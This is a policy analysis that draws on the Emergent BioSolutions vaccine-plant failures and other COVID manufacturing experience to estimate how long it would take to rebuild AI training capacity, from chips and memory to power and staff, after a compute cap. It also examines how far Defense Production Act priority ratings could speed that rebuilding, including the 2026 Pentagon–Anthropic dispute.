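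Emergent's plant and Fujifilm's in Texas belonged to a reserve that HHS had created after the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, when vaccine arrived too late to stop the virus from spreading. HHS's *Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing* (2012) announced contracts on June 15, 2012 for three centers, in Maryland, North Carolina and Texas. Contracts for the centers and a network of fill-finish plants totaled nearly $440 million over two fiscal years, according to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2014). The centers were supposed to provide at least 50 million finished doses within four months of an influenza pandemic. They could do commercial work between emergencies if they turned over their emergency capacity when HHS asked.

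Contract manufacturers supplied most of the rest. Over the previous 25 years, the drug industry had split into specialists, so a small company could invent a vaccine and hire others to make it. Two of the largest contractors, Lonza and Catalent, each had revenue of $3 billion to $5 billion in 2020. Moderna could not have planned for 100 million doses without such contractors. HHS also dealt directly with some of them, including Grand River, in Michigan, which it paid to reserve and expand fill-finish capacity. Grand River began work on Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in September 2020.

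Even Pfizer, which used its own plants, needed contractors to make room in them. It moved production of older medicines to members of a network of about 200 outside manufacturers, which included Catalent and Lonza. Pfizer therefore drew indirectly on the same pool of contract capacity as Moderna.

Nearly all of this capacity came from existing buildings, which saved a great deal of time. BioNTech bought a plant in Marburg, Germany, from Novartis and had it operating in February 2021. That May, it announced a completely new factory in Singapore that it did not expect to open until 2023. But suitable buildings were scarce. BioNTech co-founder Uğur Şahin said in January 2021 that there were no unused specialized factories ready to make the vaccine.

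The Army Corps of Engineers assessed one site and oversaw construction of two production suites there. It also oversaw seven agreements to expand capacity, some with makers of glass vials and of the nutrient liquid in which cells grow. At fill-finish plants it checked contractors' work, used its contacts with state and local governments to help manufacturers get permits, and pressed suppliers to ship equipment sooner. The State Department sped up visas for foreign engineers and technicians who had to install and certify machines made abroad. Nobody has published an estimate of the time this saved, but a determined government can shorten delays caused by permits and visas.

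### Emergent's plant in Baltimore

Federal inspectors knew that Emergent's plant had problems before HHS reserved it. On April 1, 2020, analysts at BARDA, the HHS office that funds emergency drugs and vaccines, reported "substantial evidence" that the plant did not meet manufacturing standards. That same month, FDA inspectors found that employees lacked training for their jobs and that the plant had weak safeguards against contamination. HHS still signed a $628 million contract with Emergent on May 24 and announced it on June 1.

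This account comes from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). Democratic staff wrote it, and they blame the Trump administration freely. But much of their evidence is the companies' own emails and dose counts, and briefings open to staff of both parties. Robert Kadlec, who led emergency preparedness at HHS, later said nobody had told him about the inspectors' findings before the award.

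On June 11, the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial work. Emergent started making AstraZeneca's vaccine there in late July, before it had fixed all the problems. Product safety at this plant came to depend on catching bad batches after Emergent made them, although HHS had said that early manufacturing raised the financial risk but not the product risk.

Microbes ruined seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine at Emergent's plant in October and November 2020. In December, the plant lost about 30 million Johnson & Johnson doses to contamination and an equipment failure. In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson found a batch contaminated with AstraZeneca's vaccine. A Johnson & Johnson representative later said that Emergent's workers had not been decontaminating or disposing of waste properly. HHS ended AstraZeneca's production at the plant on April 11 and paused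 Johnson & Johnson's on April 16. Emergent restarted production 117 days later, on August 11.

| Doses' worth of vaccine | Johnson & Johnson | AstraZeneca |
|---|---|---|
| Made before the shutdown and released by the FDA | 165 million | 15 million |
| Made before the shutdown and rejected or abandoned | 195 million | 46 million |
| Made before the shutdown and expired in quarantine | None reported | 60 million |
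| Made after the restart and rejected or abandoned | 225 million | None made |

Bown's total of roughly 300 million destroyed doses covers only those made before the shutdown. The plant wasted another 225 million after it restarted. Johnson & Johnson had rejected or abandoned about 90 million of these by May 2022, and the other 135 million also proved unusable, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). In all, the plant wasted about 525 million doses, and the FDA released 180 million, roughly a quarter of what the plant made.

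HHS paid Emergent $330 million before ending the contract in November 2021. Even before the shutdown, only about 37 percent of the plant's output was usable. Using that share for q in the condition for building early would raise the break-even value in the table's first row from $484 million a month to about $1.3 billion a month. Starting a plant early would then be barely worthwhile, where before it had looked like an easy decision.

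Haste was only part of what went wrong. An Emergent executive wrote in June 2020 that he had been warning his superiors about the company's quality systems "for a few years". In February 2021, according to an outside consultant, employees took warning tags off two containers of Johnson & Johnson's material about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, and put tags back on that evening. A well-managed company might have handled the same schedule much better. But officials in a hurry had few plants to choose from, and they had already paid to keep Emergent's in reserve.

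### Merck and CureVac

Merck had factories available after its own COVID-19 vaccines failed. On March 2, 2021, three days after the FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, the government agreed to pay Merck $269 million to convert plants to make the bulk material for that vaccine and to put it into vials, a stage called fill-finish. Merck's fill-finish line in Pennsylvania took seven months to come into use. Its bulk-material plant in North Carolina produced nothing in 2021. While Emergent's plant was closed, American fill-finish sites depended on bulk material from a single factory in the Netherlands.

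Merck had money, long experience and a vaccine already known to work. It followed the ordinary sequence, starting conversion only after the vaccine was proven, and its record shows how long that takes even under pressure. If officials had made the same deal in August 2020, when they signed Johnson & Johnson's production contract, the fill-finish line might have been ready in March 2021. But Merck was still hoping to make its own vaccine then, and the program would have had to pay it to prepare for a competitor's.

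CureVac, which was outside the program, was one of the six companies whose manufacturing networks Bown and Bollyky mapped. Its vaccine did not clear its trials, so the network had no authorized vaccine to make. Pfizer and Moderna had succeeded with the same technology, messenger RNA, but their success did not guarantee that every vaccine using it would work.

An idle network like CureVac's is a normal result of building early. With failure odds near 80 percent, most early factories should end up without a product, and a program that used every factory would probably be building too few. Emergent's losses had a different cause. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine worked, but the plant ruined more than half of what it made before the shutdown.

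### Staff, know-how and quality control

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) distinguishes capacity (buildings and equipment) from capability (the skilled workers, materials and quality systems that make a product reliably). The reserve plants had much more capacity than capability. Before 2020, HHS paid them mainly to produce small batches for other manufacturers. An internal HHS review concluded that they had never had enough regular work to learn how to produce quickly on a large scale. HHS had no dedicated money for regular work, and the plants had trouble attracting outside customers.

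The lack of practice mattered because a vaccine depends so much on how it is made. For a simple drug, the chemical formula may be most of what another company needs. Bown and Bollyky describe the production process as an equal part of vaccine technology. A manufacturer must show regulators that different teams, using equipment and materials from different sources, can make the same product over a long period without failure. More money can start that demonstration sooner, but it cannot shorten the period the demonstration must cover.

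Transferring the know-how was difficult but possible. By February 2021, many of the companies had told GAO that they had finished transferring their technology to their large plants. The inventors wanted the transfers to succeed and helped with them. Defense officials were less confident about their contract clause for moving an abandoned vaccine to another manufacturer. The new manufacturer would need its own experts and facilities.

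Hiring was harder to speed up. In the summer of 2020, Emergent told HHS that most of its temporary employees had little or no pharmaceutical experience. The Baltimore plant changed its senior quality director twice between August 2020 and April 2021. Teams that AstraZeneca sent in November and December concluded that poor cleaning was partly to blame for the contamination.

The Defense Department also lent 16 people to work in quality control at two vaccine plants until the companies could fill the posts. Those at Emergent were due to leave in mid-February 2021 but stayed until mid-April because the company was still hiring and training. The contamination of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine happened while they were there. A few outside staff could fill vacant posts but could not make up for an untrained workforce on the factory floor.

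Official reports from the time gave little sign of this. In March 2021, all six vaccine companies told GAO that staffing gaps were not slowing production, although Johnson & Johnson said that all its manufacturing partners had vacancies. GAO's summary of the companies' responses described AstraZeneca as "operating at full capacity in the United States". Yet a third of the commercial batches that Emergent made for AstraZeneca up to April failed. Capacity figures show what a plant could make if nothing went wrong, so they are a poor forecast for a new plant with new staff. Officials admitted they could not reliably predict dose supply more than about three weeks ahead.

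HHS has since decided to replace the reserve program with a partnership called BioMaP, which is meant to give manufacturers stronger incentives to take part. When GAO reviewed the plan in early 2023, BioMaP had no long-term funding source or detailed budget. HHS officials had said in April 2022 that they had only half the contracting staff they needed. The old program failed because it lacked steady work between emergencies, and GAO could not tell how BioMaP would provide it.

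## The parts of AI training capacity and how long each takes to replace

A vaccine maker needed a plant, materials and people who knew the process, and a shortage of any one could leave the others idle. AI training capacity has more parts, and they come from several countries. One company makes the processor, others make the memory that sits beside it, and another assembles both into a server.

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated the lead time for each stage. A fab is a chip factory.

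| Stage | Investment in computing at which it becomes the limit | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab significantly | $30 billion | 2 years |
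| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The middle column shows a company's total spending on computing, so $300 billion is not the price of a fab. Each tenfold increase in spending adds roughly a year, although the same article later uses eight months and calls four months plausible.

A country restoring the capacity it had before a cap would mostly face the delays in the upper rows, because existing fabs had already made that many chips. The last row would apply only if those fabs had closed or the country could no longer buy from them. Renting, the first row, might not be possible, because it takes no time only when somebody else has already built the data center.

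Several of these estimates now look too short. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The agency named grid connections, chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). No AI chip works without packaging and memory, so Morales (2026) oversimplifies in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* by calling the power grid the real bottleneck, ahead of AI chips.

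### Chips, packaging and memory

A fab prints circuits onto silicon wafers. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used AI chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, mostly in Taiwan and partly in Arizona. ASML, a Dutch company, supplies most of the machines used to upgrade a fab.

Buying chips from a running fab took tens of weeks in 2025. Meta, for example, needed six months to add 10,000 older Nvidia chips to one of its clusters. Expanding the fab takes longer because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines. Installing them and raising the share of working chips brings the total to about two years. Constructing a new fab takes about two and a half to three years in the United States, and the rest of Epoch AI's estimate is preparation time.

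The estimates for fabs have imprecise start and end points. Epoch AI starts counting when investors can credibly commit the money and stops somewhere between the first chip and full production.

Fabs are the slowest part to build, but a cap might do them little harm. In 2025 Nvidia used only about a fifth of TSMC's capacity, according to Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025). Orders for phone chips and other products would keep the fabs busy and their engineers in practice, whereas the reserve vaccine plants never had such regular work. When the cap ended, TSMC could make more AI chips on existing lines if other customers gave up their production slots.

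Losing access to Taiwan would be much worse, because the United States would have to wait four or five years for new fabs to replace whatever Arizona could not supply. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, a 2025 report from a Washington think tank, urged the government to support domestic chip fabrication and packaging because of this risk. OpenAI helped fund the research and would benefit from a larger chip supply, but the risk exists regardless of who funded the report.

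Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory on a shared base so data can move between them quickly. TSMC does most of this work too, chiefly in Taiwan, so a chip made in Arizona may still depend on Taiwan for packaging. Epoch AI gives no separate lead time for packaging. Packaging lines depend less on ASML's machines than fabs do, so the two years for a fab upgrade is probably an upper limit for adding lines at an existing site.

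High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of it. The third large supplier, Micron, is American but has made most of its memory in Asia.

Memory has become much scarcer since Epoch AI made its estimates. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of a 2026 IEA report, gives a lead time of one to two years for high-end memory. The IEA predicts on its own page, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, that the shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. The leading AI chip systems had less than 150 gigabytes of this memory in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte also uses three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and a new memory factory takes about two years to open.

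Analysts estimate that the memory shortage also limits the world to about 25 gigawatts (GW) of new AI servers a year through 2027. That is enough each year for about thirty campuses the size of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas. A country that suddenly wanted several more would have to take memory from other customers, much as vaccine makers took Horizon's filling slots at Catalent.

Epoch AI's figure of half a year to buy chips therefore applies only if the supplier already has the memory. A large new order placed in December 2026 would more likely take a year or longer.

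### Servers and networking

A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet about two meters tall, holds 72 AI processors and uses more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center uses, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Switches and fast cables connect the racks so that thousands of processors can work on one training run. Nvidia and Broadcom, another American company, design much of the networking equipment and rely on TSMC to make the main chips in it. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble most AI servers, in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States.

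Installing racks is quick compared with making their parts. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, started delivering racks in June 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the first building was fully working by September 26, with about 50,000 processors. Workers had therefore installed and connected about 700 racks in three to four months.

Chips also lose their value sooner than buildings. Patel and Dean assume that chips are worth nothing after three years, while buildings last 12 to 20. The three-year figure is pessimistic and depends on better chips arriving. If a cap also stopped chip development everywhere, stored chips would still be among the best available. If development continued, a country coming out of a long cap would probably keep its buildings and replace the chips.

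Newer chips would at least reduce the need for power and floor space. Abilene provides the computing power of about 1,240 Nvidia H100 chips per megawatt (MW). A second Stargate campus nearby should provide about 2,590 per MW, according to figures in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. Rebuilding Abilene's computing power with the newer chips would take a little less than half the electricity.

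### Buildings and cooling

Air alone cannot cool racks this dense. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips absorbs their heat and passes it to water, and large chillers outside the building release it. Epoch AI uses satellite images of the chillers to estimate how much power each site can use. Local contractors put up the buildings, and American companies such as Carrier and Vertiv make some of the cooling equipment.

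Construction records vary widely because the sites started with different things in place.

| Site | What was there at the start | Start of the count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Memphis | Closed appliance factory | Not defined | Over 100,000 H100s in 122 days |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Warehouse | Purchase, March 2025 | 200 MW in about 6 months |
| Stargate Abilene, first building | Open land and a substation | Land clearing, May 2024 | 103 MW in 16 months |
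| Stargate Abilene, all eight buildings | Open land and a substation | Land clearing, May 2024 | 824 MW in an estimated 29 months |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | Undeveloped site | Land clearing, September 2025 | No computing power online by July 2026 |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Colossus in a former Electrolux factory after hearing that the job would take two years. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* describes it as a 300 MW facility built in 122 days. But 100,000 H100s and their cooling need only about half that much power, so the 300 MW probably includes a later expansion.

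For Colossus 2, xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse and had 200 MW of capacity running six months later. Comparable projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported by Bisnow. SpaceX now owns Colossus 2, which was, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest AI data center in the world in November 2026.

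Abilene is a better guide to building on open land. Crusoe, the developer, began clearing the site at the end of May 2024. The first building was running 483 days later, the second in December 2025 and the next two in about May 2026. Oracle said on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a combined 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were working by November 1, bringing the cost of the campus to $31.2 billion.

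Even this well-documented project was late. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that Abilene would pass 1 GW of total power in July 2026. Total power includes cooling and other overheads, and is typically about 1.3 times the power the computers use. By that ratio, the first six buildings needed about 800 MW, so the campus needed at least one of the last two to pass 1 GW. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* moved the expected date for those two buildings from July to November, after a post by Oracle showed that less of the campus was working than Epoch AI had thought.

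Shackelford has roughly followed Abilene's pace. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that the developer cleared the land in September 2025, broke ground in December and was putting up five buildings by April 2026. The first building was due in the second half of 2026. If it opened that December, it would have taken 15 months from the clearing of the land.

Other large sites have taken between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. As of Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 GW, was due in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began.

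### What these build times leave out

Epoch AI measures construction time from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, or when a local permit shows it, until a finished building has cooling and power. If the exact completion date is unknown, it assumes that fitting out the building took 150 days after the roof went on. Some companies call a site "operational" when it is drawing power, and others when its computers are online.

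The 16-month count therefore leaves out choosing the site, arranging electricity, raising money and ordering chips. Abilene already had a 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024. That was enough for the first two buildings, so the count also leaves out the slowest part of connecting a new site to the grid.

The averages also leave out canceled projects. OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and the city of Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centers after becoming a Stargate site. A government that needed a certain amount of capacity by a certain date would have to start more sites than it expected to finish.

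Reusing a building makes construction times look even shorter. Colossus began with a factory's walls, roof, roads and utilities, which someone else had spent years providing. The Stargate project at Lordstown has a similar advantage, because a Foxconn plant there already has a substation. But such sites are limited. Patel and Dean write that American data centers used the power equipment of closed mills and factories for two decades. Most of what remains is too small for the new campuses.

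Reusing an existing building mainly gets the first chips running sooner. Colossus 2, in a converted warehouse, added about 33 MW a month in its first six months. Abilene, built on open land, had nothing running for 16 months but then added 721 MW in about 13 months, or 55 MW a month. The comparison is rough because the two figures may measure capacity differently. Still, a project on open land can grow as fast as one in a converted warehouse once its first buildings are finished.

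The converted buildings may still be the fairer comparison for a country coming out of a cap. An empty AI data center would be a better starting point than an appliance factory because it would already have heavy power lines and liquid cooling. BioNTech also saved time by buying an existing vaccine plant. Abilene's 16 months would be the safer estimate if the buildings had gone to other uses, or if new racks needed much more cooling than the old ones.

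### Power equipment and grid connections

Lead times have lengthened most for power. The newsletter's summary of the IEA report gives two to three years for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, and five years for gas turbines. Epoch AI had estimated two to three years for an entire power plant. The wait for a grid connection can reach five to ten years in many places.

GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi of Japan are the largest makers of gas turbines. Patel and Dean estimate that they will sell about 100 GW of turbines worldwide over five years, or 20 GW a year. American AI data centers alone may need 20 to 30 GW in total by late 2027. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA, but the makers are wary of expanding because they did so in the early 2000s for a boom in electricity demand that then collapsed. The newsletter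 expects them to enlarge existing factories modestly and build few new ones.

China dominates production of high-voltage transformers and of switchgear, the equipment that controls and disconnects circuits. Advanced power electronics also depend on materials from a few countries, notably China. If a cap collapsed because of a dispute with China, the United States might need Chinese equipment just when both countries were racing to rebuild.

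xAI avoided much of the wait by using turbines that already existed. It rented some and bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Mississippi, where it had seven turbines running with a capacity of about 245 MW. Only the first few buyers can do this, because there are not many spare turbines. A site that generates its own power must also install 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it uses to be reliable, according to the IEA. A data center using 1 GW would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generation. The agency doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster than the grid for large projects.

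The grid may have more room than the waiting times suggest. CSIS found essentially no spare capacity for new data centers, but the shortage occurs mainly at times of peak demand. Patel and Dean cite a Duke University study that found room for 76 GW if data centers agreed to reduce their use 0.25 percent of the time, or about 22 hours a year. A training run could pause for those hours with little harm, since engineers regularly save its progress.

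Speculative applications also lengthen the queue. In Texas, large users were waiting to connect 63 GW in December 2024 and more than 230 GW by January 2026, while the state's record demand was 85 GW. Many of those projects will never be built, but the grid operator still has to study them.

A data center left idle by a cap would already have its transformers and grid connection. Keeping these could save more time than keeping the chips, provided the utility had not promised the power to another customer.

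### Skilled staff

Building a large site takes thousands of people. Abilene had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, and Patel and Dean later put its workforce at over 5,000. At the higher figure, building 100 GW of data centers at the same time would take about 417,000 people. The country has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, enough for a few urgent projects if the pay is high. Building everywhere at once would be much harder, since an electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years.

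Epoch AI's 2025 estimates leave out the time needed to train workers for a large expansion of chip production. TSMC's engineers would probably stay in practice during a cap by making other chips, but American construction crews might move to other trades.

The people who run large training jobs are fewer and harder to replace. They find faulty chips, keep thousands of processors working together and restart a run when part of the system fails. Patel and Dean note that each new generation of chips needs debugging time beyond the two years they allow for building a gigawatt site. No standard figure exists for how long a new team takes to learn this work. Some experienced staff would stay in practice if the cap allowed companies to run existing models or train smaller ones.

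An inexperienced training team's mistakes would be easier to undo than those at Emergent's vaccine plant. Engineers can usually restart a failed training run from the last saved copy of the model, so they lose time and electricity but not chips.

### Which parts the United States makes

American companies design most of the important chips, but the factories are mainly in Asia. The United States is stronger in buildings, cooling and gas turbines. Priority ratings would be easier to apply to some of these suppliers than to others.

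| Part | Lead time in late 2026 | Main places of production | Made in the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI processors | Half a year or more to buy; 2 years to upgrade a fab; 4–5 for a new one | Taiwan | Partly, in Arizona |
| Advanced packaging | Probably up to 2 years for new lines | Taiwan | Mostly not |
| High-bandwidth memory | 1–2 years | South Korea | Mostly not |
| Servers and networking | 3–4 months to install once chips are available | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | Partly |
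| Buildings and cooling | About 6 months in an existing building; 16 on open land | On site; cooling equipment from several countries | Mostly |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | United States, Germany, Japan | Partly |
| Transformers and switchgear | 2–3 years for transformers | China is the largest producer | Partly |
| Grid connections | Up to 5–10 years in many places | On site | Yes, with some imported equipment |
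| Skilled staff | 4–5 years to train an electrician; no standard figure for AI training teams | United States for data centers; Taiwan and South Korea for most chip production | Partly |

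## Priority ratings applied to AI

Much of the wait for turbines, transformers and memory comes from other buyers' earlier orders, and a priority rating moves an order ahead of them. As of December 5, 2026, the government could still issue ratings, but that power was due to expire on December 11.

### The Act's status in December 2026

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again from October to November 2025. Congress has since extended it three times.

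| Law that extended the Act | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| Stopgap spending law, November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Annual defense law, December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap spending law, September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The September extension changes only the date, as the draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) shows. The whole spending package passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

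In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would also let the president use priority ratings only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The end of a compute cap is none of these, so the president would first have to declare a national emergency, as President Trump did over energy in January 2025. No companion bill had appeared in the Senate by August.

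According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a few of the Act's provisions never expire, including the one that protects companies from damages if they break other contracts to obey an order under the Act. During a lapse, companies would keep that protection, but the government could not place new rated orders.

If Congress keeps renewing the ratings authority at the current pace, a cap lasting several years would span several expiry dates. If the cap collapsed suddenly during a lapse, officials would have to wait for Congress before using any ratings. The 2025 lapse lasted about six weeks, longer than the one-month restart time that shortened the agreement by four months in Gan's model.

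### Energy money and energy orders

Since 2025 the Trump administration has relied heavily on Title III of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government lend to companies, subsidize them or promise to buy their products. It used Title III for minerals in March 2025 and for energy in April 2026. In June 2026 it used the Act to rebuild weapon stocks after fighting with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

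Two of the April decisions cover equipment that AI data centers need. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026) declares large-scale energy infrastructure essential to national defense and authorizes the Energy Department to support its construction. *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026) does the same for transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers, substations and the special steel used in transformer cores. It cites limited domestic production, long waits and dependence on imports as reasons.

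Neither document mentions data centers. A power plant or substation built for a data center could qualify for support, but the computers inside the data center probably could not. The determinations also do not move anyone up a queue. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* says they do not directly require companies to do anything. At first they also had no projects, budgets or award dates, according to the construction magazine ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*.

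By October the administration was distributing some Defense Production Act money, but Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that it was going to projects Republicans favored, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. That month the administration also used the Act to raise gasoline and diesel production, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) cites experts who doubted this would lower prices. A president rebuilding AI capacity would face the same pressure to give money and priority to political allies.

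Ratings for energy equipment have changed more quietly. A 2012 executive order divides the Act's powers among departments. Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) calls it the government's "operating manual" for the Act. Trump amended the order twice in 2026. The second amendment, issued on September 8 as the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), gave the Interior Department the same rating powers over energy as the Energy Department. Each department can act without the other, and a White House energy council settles their disputes.

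The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026) copies the Energy Department's existing rules with minor edits and skips the usual wait for public comments. Even so, 87 days passed between the order and the rule, which was due to take effect on December 4, one week before the underlying power was set to expire. A government that wanted to use ratings on the first day after a cap would need to write its regulations beforehand.

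Interior also sets out what the statute requires for each kind of order.

| What the government wants to do | What it must find |
|---|---|
| Put a contract first, or allocate materials, services or facilities | The step is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense |
| Control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market | The material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and defense needs cannot be met otherwise without serious disruption |
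| Put orders first, or allocate goods, to maximize domestic energy supplies | The goods are scarce, critical and essential for energy work that cannot reasonably go ahead without the order |

The Congressional Research Service describes the scarcity finding in the second row as a condition for any use of ratings. In the wording that Interior quotes, the finding is required only for controlling a civilian market, so the government could rate an order for one data center without making that finding. The energy test in the third row could support ratings for a gas plant that powers a data center, but not for AI servers, which consume energy rather than supply it.

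### Does the Act cover AI?

In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on training runs above 10^26 operations, including their security measures and safety-test results. The order relied on the Act's power to collect information about industry. It did not make any company accept a contract or put a customer first, so it settled little about priority ratings. Critics said Congress had meant the power for surveying defense suppliers, and that Biden had used it to regulate a commercial product. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

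The libertarian Cato Institute raises a more general objection. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of "national defense" until the Act became an all-purpose tool for subsidizing favored industries. Supporters of wider use reply that military strength depends on the whole industrial base.

The supporters have the better legal case for AI hardware. The statute leaves the judgment largely to the president, who may rate contracts that he "deems necessary or appropriate" for defense. The armed forces already use AI. They used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid on Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). A Defense Department order for servers to train a military model would look much like its orders for other electronics.

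An attempt to control how an AI company's model behaves would be much easier to challenge. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses". The deadline was 5:01 p.m. on February 27, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Hegseth threatened that if the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act.

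Accounts differ on what the government would have used the Act to demand. Axios reported that Hegseth would make Anthropic tailor its model to the military's needs. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described a plan to use the existing software without the company's agreement. The difference matters because a supplier may reject a rated order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell a version of Claude without its safeguards.

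Anthropic would also have had an argument against handing over its existing model. The priority rules let a supplier turn down a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic's limits on use are arguably among those terms. The government could answer that this exception is meant for matters such as payment and delivery. It could also rewrite the exception, which is in the regulations, not the statute.

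The two threats were also hard to reconcile. A court might ask how a product could be too risky for the military's suppliers to use and yet so essential that the government had to compel its sale. On the day of the deadline, Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) called the steps unprecedented and warned of a "massive legal fight". The Act's maximum fine of $10,000 would have done little to deter a company then worth $380 billion, so the government would have had to ask a court to enforce its order.

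A similar dispute could delay reassembly if the government needed an unwilling company's help. The people who know how to keep a large training run going work for a few AI companies. The government could place a priority-rated contract for a company's services, but the Act exempts employment contracts, so the government could not stop the company's employees from resigning.

### What a rated order could speed up

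How far a contract's priority rating reached would depend on the contract's wording. If the Defense Department gave a company a rated contract to train a model, the company's chips would probably count as production equipment, because they are used to make the model but don't become part of it. The company would then need separate permission to rate its orders for chips. If the department bought the servers or the finished data center instead, the hardware would be the product, and the rating would pass down to the makers of its parts, such as switches and cooling equipment.

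The statute covers any contract the president considers necessary for national defense and does not require the government to be the buyer, so a rating could in principle support a private company's own data center. A rating on a direct government purchase would be easier to defend in court.

| Part | Who would have to obey | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | American factories | Large, because the queue is long |
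| Transformers and switchgear | American factories | Large for types made in the United States, none for imports |
| Grid connections | Perhaps the utility | Uncertain |
| Finished AI chips and servers | Nvidia and American assemblers | Large for one project, none for total supply |
| Memory and packaging | Micron and plants in the United States | Small |
| Machines for new fabs | American parts suppliers, but not ASML in the Netherlands | Small |
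| Skilled staff | Nobody | None |

A rating removes only the part of a lead time that an order spends waiting its turn:

time with a rating = time to make the item + time to fill rated orders already ahead

If a gas turbine takes five years to arrive but only an assumed one year to build, a priority rating could shorten the wait by up to four years. A data center using 1 GW from its own power plant needs about 1.5 GW of turbines, or around four weeks of world production at Patel and Dean's estimate of 20 GW a year. If American factories made a quarter of the world's turbines, the order would take up nearly four months of their production, and every unrated customer in their queue would wait that much longer.

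Transformers are similar, but a shortage further up the supply chain could limit a rating's benefit. An American transformer maker could pass its rating to an American producer of core steel. If there were too little steel to fill all the rated orders, transformer makers would have the same problem that mask makers had with meltblown fabric.

The government could try to rate a contract to connect a data center to the grid or supply its electricity, because Title I covers services and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), Congress has made energy a strategic and critical material under it. The utility would still have to study the effect on the grid and build any missing lines. The provisions that Interior quotes do not mention permits, so state regulators might well resist an order to skip permitting.

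One rated project would do little to disrupt the server market. If the world adds 25 GW of AI servers a year, refilling a campus the size of Stargate Abilene would take about 12 days of global production, or 6.6 percent of production if spread over six months. Without a priority rating, the same order might wait a year or longer for memory.

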